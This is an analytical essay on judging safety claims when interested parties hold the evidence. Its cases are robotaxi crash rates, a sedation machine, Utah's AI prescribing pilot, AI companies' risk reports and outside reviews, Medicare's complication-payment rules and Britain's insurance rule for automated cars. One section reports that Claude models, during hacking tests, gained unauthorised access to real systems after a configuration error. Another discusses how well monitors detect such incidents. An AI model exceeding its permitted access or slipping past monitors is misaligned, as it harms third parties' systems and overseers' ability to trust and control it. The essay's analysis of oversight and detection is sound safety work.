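Reducing the requirement to 5 million miles wouldn't solve the problem. Human drivers would have 8 airbag crashes over that distance, and a fleet could have at most 1 and still show a 20% reduction with the same confidence. A fleet whose true crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers would have only a 28% chance of passing. A strict rule would therefore protect Waymo from new competitors as well as the public from unsafe cars.

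A regulator could let small fleets grow in steps. A new company might drive its first 5 million miles in a limited area. It would have to stop if it reached 15 airbag crashes, because the 95% interval would then lie entirely above the human rate. If it stayed below 15, it could expand gradually and would not have to prove a 20% reduction until 50 million miles. The regulator would accept more uncertainty while a fleet is small and can do less harm.

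## Safety claims without a crash count: medical AI and AI company risk reports

Setting a pass mark for a robotaxi fleet requires a crash count, a mileage and a human benchmark. Most other AI systems lack at least one of these numbers. Nobody publishes how often doctors choose the wrong acne cream, and chatbots have no agreed unit of use equivalent to a mile. Outsiders trying to judge the safety of these systems therefore depend even more on whoever holds the records.

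### Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients

Sedasys was a machine for sedating patients during colonoscopies and similar examinations. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, developed it to give propofol, a fast-acting anesthetic, without an anesthesia specialist in charge. According to *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, it controlled the depth of sedation based on blood pressure, blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, heart rhythm and whether the patient still responded to sounds.

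The main danger is that propofol can quickly turn drowsiness into unconsciousness, and an unconscious patient may stop breathing. The company's main trial had about 1,000 patients, of whom roughly half received the machine. This is enough to compare common problems, such as brief drops in oxygen, but not deaths. If none of 500 patients dies, the highest risk of death compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves:

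*(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.006, or 1 in 167*

No doctor would accept a risk anywhere near that high for a routine examination of a healthy person, so the case for the machine had to depend partly on how it worked and who would be in the room.

*J&J’s Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*, in The Gray Sheet, reports that in May 2009 an expert panel advising the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended approving Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys system if the label required a three-person team. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had objected at the panel's meeting. AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports that the FDA refused approval in 2010 despite the panel's recommendation. Johnson & Johnson appealed through a rarely used procedure, and the agency approved the system in May 2013. The company's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval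 (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) describes the permitted use as minimal-to-moderate sedation of healthy patients.

### Safety objections and lost fees

The anesthesiologists stood to lose a lot of income, which, like taxi drivers' wages, does not rise with injuries. Sedation cost about $2,000 per procedure with an anesthesia professional and $150 to $200 with the machine, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016). Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* puts the potential American market at 15 million procedures. If the machine had replaced a specialist in a tenth of them, payments for sedation would have fallen by at least $2.7 billion (1.5 million × $1,800).

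Their objections were specific enough to check. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists a lack of safety data, limits on how well the machine measured oxygen and carbon dioxide, and its inability to prevent and manage loss of consciousness. The last is the most serious, because a machine can stop the drug but somebody has to hold the patient's airway open. The panel's three-person team and the restriction to healthy patients reduce this danger. The FDA also had doubts and earned nothing from sedation, so the objections are hard to dismiss as a pretext.

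Professional opposition may have helped delay Sedasys, but the machine still reached the market. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016, less than three years after its approval. According to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, only a handful of facilities used it, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on other devices. Engadget, citing two trade publications, attributes the withdrawal to poor sales, which is compatible with the company's explanation.

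The reasons for the poor sales are less clear. Anesthesiologists may have discouraged their hospitals from buying the machine. It was also restricted to healthy patients and lighter sedation, and a three-person team costs money. If an insurer paid the anesthesiologist's fee separately, the clinic would have paid for the machine while the insurer kept the saving, much as Zachariah Allen's insurer stood to benefit from his fire pump.

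SEDASYS was also recalled after Ethicon found in May 2015 that disinfecting methods outside its instructions had degraded the plastic of the control unit. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists the recall as Class 1, the FDA's most serious category. A researcher could separate these causes by comparing clinics that had anesthesiologists on staff with clinics that did not, but the device had only a handful of buyers, too few for that comparison.

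### Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and is supervised in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

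The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and bars any suggestion that Utah endorses the product. Nolla must monitor its own system and may give data to the state and to outside auditors the state has vetted. The company can't use its terms of service to limit its liability for physical harm, which gives it a financial reason to prevent injuries, including those no reviewer would notice.

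The stages are a sensible way to find common mistakes but are weak at finding rare ones. The table shows the chance that at least one patient suffers a given harm while a physician is still reviewing every case.

| True rate of the harm | Among the first 100 patients | Among the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Even these figures are generous, because a physician can stop a bad prescription during the first stage. Like those of a supervised robotaxi, the results from that stage do not describe the AI alone. Only the next 400 patients test the AI's own decisions. If none of them is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 134. A single case of harm would also not show whether the AI did worse than a doctor, because there is no agreed human benchmark.

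The weekly samples would help less than their number suggests. Suppose 10,000 people use the service, 10 of them have a serious reaction, and physicians check a tenth of all cases. The sample has a 35% chance of missing all 10. A physician who did check one of those 10 cases might still see a reasonable prescription, because the reaction came two weeks after the AI wrote it. Asking every patient a few questions a month later would find more of these reactions than rereading prescriptions.

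The first stage could produce better evidence if the physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, because a doctor who only has to click "approve" may agree too easily. If two doctors judged each case separately, the state could also measure how often doctors disagree with each other, which is part of the missing benchmark.

Patients' main protection is therefore the short list of treatments, which limits the harm from a wrong choice. Five hundred acne cases without problems would be weak evidence for letting the AI prescribe stronger drugs, which can cause more severe harm.

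Doctors also have fees at stake here, since a cheap subscription can replace a paid visit. The anesthesiologists' complaint about insufficient safety data would apply to any claim that the pilot had ruled out rare reactions. It would be a weaker argument against running the pilot, since collecting data on the AI's prescriptions requires letting it write some.

### Risk reports that developers write themselves

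Companies that develop the most capable AI models face a harder version of this problem, because the harms they worry about most have never happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. One danger is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its argument from eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The argument resembles the safety case that the SELF DRIVE Act would require from makers of driverless cars.

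Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons had lapsed for about 11 months, affecting 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that wanted only to look safe would have left both out. But readers can't verify the change from "very low" to "low" the way they can recalculate a crash rate.

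METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several parts of these reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's current models automating research was very low, but found that the February report did not establish this. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

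Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, their clean record so far is weak evidence that more capable successors will be safe.

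### Counting failures that someone has to look for

A car crash leaves damage and usually a witness, but an AI model's misbehaviour may be recorded only in a transcript that nobody has read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the number of known incidents depends on how people search for them. During tests of their hacking skills, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

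Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds, using an automated filter that passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

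The first search gives a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts and the last gives one per 120 million, which makes the same behaviour look about 2,500 times rarer. Most of the added transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything, so they are like miles driven on an empty road. The first rate is more informative about what Claude does when it has access by mistake.

Finding the four known incidents again is only a modest test of the search. A method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. These four were also easier to find than unknown incidents would be, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

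Reviewers could measure detection by planting failures. Suppose they hide 50 staged incidents among real transcripts and the company's monitors catch 40, or 80%. If the monitors also find 4 real incidents, the best estimate of the true number is 4 ÷ 0.8, or 5. This correction works like the one for crashes that human drivers never report. The estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to detect than staged ones. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and preliminarily agreed to assess them again.

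### Who may see, redact and publish

Anthropic could have blocked or redacted METR's October review but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that on October 15 the company announced broader access for METR, under terms that do not let Anthropic veto the results. Anthropic can still require redactions.

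Anthropic removed far more of the evidence from the next assessment, in November, in which METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The October reviewers had read only a risk report, whereas the November team saw extensive internal data, so there was much more to remove. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's independence.

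Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping it secret may slow a dangerous race and also protects the company's lead over competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, but METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the assessors have described their terms in some detail.

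| Review | What reviewers see | What the company controls | What reviewers may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither | Their conclusions in full |
| METR on Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data | Can redact non-public information | Conclusions, and the effect of redactions |
| Apollo Research on OpenAI | Selected models, training data and staff | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, and the effect of redactions |
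| Transluce on OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Can request redactions and decides on further access | Results on released models only |

The Transluce terms leave the largest gap. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they may not publish results about such models. New dangers are likely to appear in those models first. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the company's managers will read them.

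Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This may prevent errors based on office gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish the informal remarks most likely to reveal an unknown problem. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

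### The reviewers' and critics' own interests

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access." Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none could read the company's internal messages. Nightingale might want such access itself, but Transluce also writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for these assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

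METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's access and some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR itself disclosed those ties and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments. However, companies supply the access and computing credit it needs, and could withdraw both from an evaluator that offends them.

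METR has nevertheless published findings that Anthropic would not have chosen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is evidence against the charge that METR approves whatever Anthropic writes. It is weaker evidence that METR would disagree as openly if its finding could stop a product launch, when Anthropic would have much more to lose.

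Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but it is awkward for a company to independently assess a possible buyer. Goodfire's findings could still be correct and useful to OpenAI's engineers, but a regulator would want another team to repeat the important ones.

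## Paying institutions so that less harm does not cost them money

Evidence rules and outside reviewers make it harder for an interested party to distort a result, but they don't remove its interest in doing so. Governments can address that interest by changing how institutions are paid, so that an institution no longer loses money when fewer people get hurt. This requires a record of how much harm occurred, and the people who keep that record often work for the institution being paid.

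### Medicare's refusal to pay for some complications

Since October 2008, Medicare has not let hospitals move a patient into a better-paid category because of certain complications acquired in their care. The original eight included bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes that run into a large vein), urinary infections from catheters, severe pressure ulcers and injuries from falls. Medicare still pays the hospital the basic amount for whatever brought the patient in.

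In an invented example, an infection adds $10,000 to the hospital's costs and moves the patient into a category that pays $12,000 more.

| What happens | Extra payment | Extra cost | Effect on the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, before the rule | $12,000 | $10,000 | +$2,000 |
| Infection, recorded as acquired in the hospital | $0 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Infection, recorded as present on admission | $12,000 | $10,000 | +$2,000 |
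| No infection | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The rule makes preventing the infection worth $10,000. But once a patient has caught it, recording it as present on admission is worth $12,000, and changing a code takes much less work than changing how nurses handle catheters.

### Did infections fall?

*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) compared infection rates before and after the nonpayment rule in 398 hospitals or health systems, using data from January 2006 to March 2011. It found no measurable effect on either central-line or catheter infections.

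*Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters, Daniels and colleagues, 2015) found a more favourable result in a larger sample. The study used a nursing database with 1,381 contributing hospitals, but only 699 of them reported central-line infections and 601 reported catheter infections. After the rule took effect, the trend in central-line infections improved by 11% and the trend in catheter infections by 10%. Injuries from falls and severe pressure ulcers kept declining at about the same pace as before.

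The 11% is a change in trend, and much of it comes from the period before the rule. Waters and colleagues estimated that central-line infections were growing by a factor of 1.06 per period before October 2008 and shrinking by a factor of 0.94 afterwards:

*0.94 ÷ 1.06 = 0.89, an improvement of 11%*

They had only nine months of infection data from before the rule, and the growth in those months could have been chance. If infections had been level, the same decline afterwards would count as a 6% improvement. Lee and colleagues had 33 months of earlier data, which gives a more reliable baseline.

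Hospitals were also learning to prevent these infections independently of the payment rule. A Michigan project reported in 2006 that more than 100 intensive care units had cut central-line infections by up to 66%, and Waters and colleagues credit it with convincing doctors that such infections were not inevitable. The rule took effect on the same day for every hospital that treated Medicare patients, so the study had no exempt group for comparison. Waters and colleagues think the rule worked for infections because staff already knew how to prevent them, whereas nobody had a reliable method for preventing falls. Their explanation is plausible, but the spread of the Michigan methods would produce the same pattern without any change in payment.

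### What hospitals wrote on their claims

Billing records changed more clearly than infection rates did. In *Impact of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services hospital-acquired conditions policy*, Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues found an immediate drop in how often hospitals billed for the two infections, but warned that this might reflect new coding habits rather than healthier patients.

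Calderwood, Kawai and colleagues (2018), in *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services hospital-acquired conditions policy*, then examined 65 million Medicare hospital stays to find out why the rule had done so little. After it took effect, hospitals marked 82% of central-line infections and 91% of catheter infections as present on admission, a large increase. The rule also affected payment for only 0.4% of stays with a central-line infection code and 5.7% of those with a catheter infection code, probably in part because a patient sick enough to need a central line usually has another diagnosis that justifies the higher payment category. The example above, in which an honestly recorded infection costs the hospital $12,000, therefore describes the rule's intended effect, which seldom occurred.

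A high share of infections marked as present on admission does not prove miscoding, because a patient can arrive with an infected catheter, for instance from a nursing home. In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati tested for miscoding by comparing states that already had strict rules on reporting such infections, with detailed reports and investigations of causes, with states that did not. Hospitals under strict rules should cause fewer infections and notice more of those that patients bring with them. The claims contradicted this expectation, which suggests that hospitals in the other states were mislabelling their own infections or leaving them out. Bastani and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 of the nearly 60,000 infections billed each year as present on admission were acquired in the hospital, at a cost to Medicare of $200 million.

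That sum implies that Medicare would have saved nearly $20,000 on each of these infections if hospitals had recorded them correctly, but Calderwood and colleagues found that correct recording hardly ever changed the payment. The estimate of how many infections hospitals mislabelled may be sound even if the dollar estimate is too high.

Direct checks of patients' records have found different amounts of miscoding. Bastani and colleagues cite a review of 80 records at the University of Michigan's hospitals that found it common, and a federal review of a few hundred records nationwide that found very little. They take no position on whether the miscoding is deliberate. Coders work from doctors' and nurses' notes, and a hurried note may omit when an infection began.

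Audits can reduce the temptation, but only if they are frequent or the fines are large. Suppose a hospital gains $12,000 by miscoding a case, and auditors check 5% of cases. The fine, on top of repaying the money, must be at least $228,000 to remove the expected gain:

*(0.95 × $12,000) ÷ 0.05 = $228,000*

If auditors concentrate on suspicious claims and check a quarter of them, $36,000 is enough. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) reports that Bastani and colleagues recommend these targeted audits along with more mandatory reporting. It adds that hospitals that report high infection rates may be the better ones, because they look harder for infections and report them honestly.

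### A larger penalty

In October 2014 Medicare added a penalty that hospitals are less likely to escape just because of how they coded a case. Each year it ranks hospitals by their rates of certain complications and cuts all Medicare payments to the worst quarter by 1%. A hospital that receives $100 million a year from Medicare loses $1 million if it ranks just inside that quarter and nothing if it ranks just outside.

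Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, tested the penalty with the method Ho and Neidell used for fluoridation. Gai compared infections after hysterectomies and colon surgery, which count towards the penalty, with infections after four groups of operations that do not. None of the eight comparisons showed a significant effect, and in six the results were slightly worse for the targeted infections. The estimates are imprecise. For example, relative to orthopaedic operations, colon surgery had 4.2 more infections per 1,000 patients after the penalty began, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 fewer to 10.4 more. Gai also warns that billing codes identify these infections poorly. Other evaluations have had mixed results, with some finding fewer complications overall.

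Because Medicare ranks hospitals against one another, a quarter of them lose money even if every hospital improves. Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, found that major teaching hospitals that serve many poor patients were twice as likely to lose money as non-teaching hospitals that serve fewer. This may be because they give worse care, treat sicker patients or find more of the infections they cause.

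For infections, this programme uses counts that staff take from patients' charts instead of billing codes, so a hospital can no longer lower its count by relabelling claims. It can still do so by ordering fewer laboratory tests, which leaves some infections undetected. This would be worse than miscoding, because patients with undetected infections also go untreated.

### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

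Britain chose a different payment rule for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, part of which took effect in April 2021, the government keeps a list of vehicles that count as automated. If an insured car on the list causes an accident while driving itself, section 2 makes the insurer liable to anyone who suffers damage. This includes the car's user, who could not normally claim on their own liability cover. If the car is uninsured, the owner is generally liable.

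The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains that the insurer must rely on existing common law and product-liability law to do this. The difficult argument about whether the software was defective still takes place, but the injured person doesn't have to win it or wait for it to end before being paid.

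Suppose a driverless car turns across a cyclist's path and breaks the cyclist's leg, causing $210,000 in medical bills, lost wages and other losses. The times, costs and chances below are invented.

| | British rule | US product-liability suit |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist | The car's insurer | The manufacturer |
| What the cyclist must prove | The car was driving itself and caused the crash | A defect in the car or its software caused the crash |
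| Time until payment | 8 months | 3 years |
| Legal and expert costs | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| What the cyclist keeps after winning | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of winning | 95% | 70% |
| Average result | $190,000 | $70,000 |
| What the public learns | Little, unless the insurer later sues | Court filings and trial evidence, unless the parties settle |

The American costs are a one-third lawyer's fee and $40,000 for experts, which the lawyer pays if the case fails. At those odds, the award would have to reach about $467,000 for the American suit to be worth as much to the cyclist as the British claim. That can happen, because American juries sometimes award large sums for pain or to punish a company. Many American cases also end faster than this one, since a robotaxi operator may prefer to settle to avoid publicity.

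The British claim could also go worse than the table suggests, because the insurer might argue that the cyclist, not the car, caused the crash. If both caused it, section 3 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* lets the insurer pay less.

After paying a claim, the insurer must decide whether to try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It isn't worth spending $40,000 on experts to recover $15,000, so an injured person with a small loss would rarely bring such a case. But an insurer that has paid 50 claims of $15,000 for the same fault can spread the $40,000 across $750,000 of possible recoveries. The British rule should therefore make manufacturers pay for some minor but frequent faults that people rarely sue over in the United States.

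It also gives people new reasons to conceal what happened. A private owner who crashed while driving could say that the software was in control, and a manufacturer could say that it was not. Insurers will therefore need the car's time-stamped record of whether the system was active. The British government acknowledged this in a consultation, according to Browne Jacobson's *Autonomous vehicles framework government consultation signals new era for motor insurance*. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the government is considering giving insurers wider access to vehicle data, while manufacturers want limits on what they must share. A critic quoted by Traffic Technology Today objects that a promise to share data "where necessary" is too vague without a legal duty. The objection is sound, because the manufacturer holds the evidence and would owe the insurer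 money if it revealed a defect.

Britain has had little chance to see how well the rule works for robotaxis. According to Insurance Times, the government planned to pilot self-driving services in spring 2026 and to fully implement a broader law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, only from the second half of 2027.

### Do premiums deter unsafe design better than lawsuits?

Tabarrok, who blamed trial lawyers for obstructing driverless cars, wants the United States to adopt something like the British rule. In Marginal Revolution, he argues that insurance "almost certainly" deters unsafe design better than lawsuits do. Driverless fleets produce so much data that insurers could base each company's premium on its record, so a company that made its cars safer would soon pay less. A verdict comes years after the crash and depends partly on the jury and the place. Tabarrok also expects insurers and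 manufacturers to settle disputes cheaply because they would deal with each other repeatedly.

Tabarrok cites no study that compares the two as deterrents. The mutual fire insurers provide some historical support, since they charged mill owners less for safer mills and sent engineers to inspect them. The Swiss Re studies also show that claims data can distinguish Waymo's cars from human drivers after 25.3 million miles. But insurers do not yet share Tabarrok's confidence, since NAMIC's members say they lack the claims data to price automated miles separately.

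Premiums reflect a fleet's overall record better than they reveal a new fault. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or 67 over the roughly 100 million miles they drove in the first half of 2026. If a software update caused ten more, the total would be 77, and luck alone would produce a total at least that high about one time in eight. An insurer that looked only at the total could easily miss the fault, but it would still pay for those ten crashes and could pass on the cost in later premiums without learning the cause. A smaller company's crash rate would vary much more by chance.

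Defenders of lawsuits reply that a court can force a company to hand over evidence and punish it for hiding any. Their best example is Tesla's long denial that it had key data on a fatal 2019 crash. Of the $243 million verdict, $43 million was compensation and the rest was punitive damages. An insurance premium based on the cost of injuries would reflect at most the $43 million, and would be the same for an honest company as for one that withheld evidence.

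Charging a company more than the harm it caused makes economic sense when it can hide its responsibility in some cases. If it does so in four cases out of five, it would have to pay five times the damage in the remaining case to face the full cost. Tesla's total was about 5.7 times the compensation, which would be the right multiple if such cases came to light about 18% of the time. Nobody knows the real percentage, and juries do not set punitive damages this way, so the amount could be far too high or too low. This supports Tabarrok's complaint that verdicts are a noisy signal, but premiums provide no signal about concealment.

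Lawsuits also expose less than their defenders suggest. Smith, who described the Tesla case to the Senate, points out that the victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers and had not agreed to arbitration. Hinkle objects that in arbitration the company chooses the arbitrator and nobody can appeal, even if the arbitrator gets the law wrong. The pedestrian dragged by a Cruise robotaxi in 2023 settled with the company on secret terms, and the public learned about Cruise's false report through a criminal case instead. Private settlements between insurers and manufacturers, which Tabarrok counts as an advantage of the British rule, could hide the same facts.

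Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) opposes changing the rules in either direction for now. It comments on a bill that would assign liability for product defects and negligent operation, and argues that there is no evidence that existing law is inadequate. But there have been so few serious driverless crashes that courts have had little opportunity to show whether it is adequate. The comment quotes Smith's earlier warning to distinguish reducing the cost of injuries from merely shifting it. The British rule shifts the cost to insurers. It reduces the cost only if insurers recover enough from manufacturers, or charge enough for risky cars, to change how companies design their cars.

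A legislature could get both quick payment and disclosure by having insurers pay victims first and requiring them to send the regulator the evidence from every claim against a manufacturer, including those they settle. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, which sets out the British Department for Transport's plans, separates payment from investigation in a similar way, with one chapter on insurance and another on sanctions and incident investigation. Independent investigation matters most when the robotaxi company bears its own insurance risk, because then no outside insurer will ask what went wrong.

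Basing premiums on claims records also gives operators a reason to hide harm. An operator whose premium rises after every claim can pay the owner of a dented car directly and ask them to keep quiet. The insurer's record would then understate the fleet's crashes. American operators must already report many such crashes to the federal government, so an insurer could compare those reports with the claims it receives.

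### Paying for readiness

A trauma center needs surgeons, nurses and an operating room available at all hours, whether or not anyone crashes. If it is paid only for treating patients, fewer crashes reduce its income but not the cost of staying ready. Cities avoid this problem with fire stations by paying for crews and engines instead of for each fire.

Suppose a center spends $20 million a year on readiness and another $10,000 per patient. It treats 2,000 patients a year and charges $20,000 each, so it breaks even. Now suppose the number of patients falls by 15%. That is roughly what would happen if all car accidents disappeared, since Krishnan estimates that they account for 14.5% of trauma visits.

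| | Patients | Income | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid per patient, before | 2,000 | $40 million | $40 million | $0 |
| Paid per patient, after | 1,700 | $34 million | $37 million | −$3 million |
| $20 million for readiness plus $10,000 per patient, after | 1,700 | $37 million | $37 million | $0 |

With the readiness payment, the center neither gains nor loses money when someone is injured. Insurers and governments save $3 million instead of $6 million when injuries fall, but they keep a center that might otherwise close.

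The amounts must be close to the real costs. If the payment per patient were $8,000, the center would lose $2,000 on each patient and have a reason to send ambulances elsewhere. If it were $12,000, the center would still make $2,000 from each injury it treated. The payer also has to review the $20 million periodically, because a region with far fewer injuries may need fewer centers, and surgeons who rarely operate get out of practice.

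A center paid this way has less reason to welcome injuries but more reason to hide that it is not ready. It could save money by listing a surgeon who is also on call at another hospital, or by leaving a night shift short of nurses, and no one might notice until a patient waited too long. The payer could check by making unannounced calls at night and recording how long each surgeon takes to arrive. The payer should also count how often the center turns ambulances away.

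### Compensating people who lose income

Paying a service to stay ready makes sense only if people still need it when injuries fall. A body shop with fewer cars to repair, or a taxi driver whose passengers have switched to robotaxis, would need compensation for lost income instead.

Society could, in principle, afford to compensate the institutions that lose revenue when crashes fall. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that crashes in 2019 cost $339.8 billion, of which about $194 billion went to emergency services, medical care, legal work, insurance administration and property damage. If crashes fell by half, the country would save about $170 billion a year and these trades would lose about $97 billion in revenue. The government could replace all of that revenue for less than the country saved. Replacing only lost profits and wages would cost much less, because a shop that repairs fewer cars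 also buys fewer parts. These figures leave out the cost of the driverless cars themselves.

Collecting the money is harder, since the savings are spread across everyone who buys insurance or avoids an injury. One option is a levy of one cent on each driverless mile. At Waymo's early 2026 mileage, it would raise about $2 million a year, or 50 cents for each of the 4 million Americans who drive for a living. If driverless cars covered a tenth of all miles driven in the US, it would raise $3.3 billion a year. If one in ten of those drivers had lost their job by then, that would provide about $8,000 a year for each of the 400,000 affected.

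Workers have a stronger claim to compensation than companies because few taxi drivers have a second trade, while an investor in a chain of repair shops can own other shares. Taxi drivers' wages do not depend on people being harmed, so paying them would address a different source of opposition from the one hospitals and law firms might have. When a senator asked about lost jobs, Smith admitted, "I don't have good answers", and recommended early-warning systems that track job losses as they happen. Smith also notes that the driverless-car industry has so far created far more jobs than it has eliminated, which is another reason to base payments on actual losses rather than forecasts.

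The payment formula should not depend on anything the recipient controls. If a state paid repair shops for every job they lost compared with 2025, a shop could earn money by turning customers away. The state would avoid this by basing payments on the fall in crashes across the county. Drivers could receive a fixed sum based on their past earnings, whether or not they found new work, so the payment would not reward them for staying unemployed.

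Compensation can also silence useful critics. Drivers' unions now look for faults in robotaxis because they want to keep the cars off the road. If union members received a share of a levy on robotaxi miles, they would lose money whenever a regulator suspended a fleet, and their unions would have a reason to say nothing about its crashes. Paying the drivers from general taxes would avoid giving them a stake in how far the cars drive.
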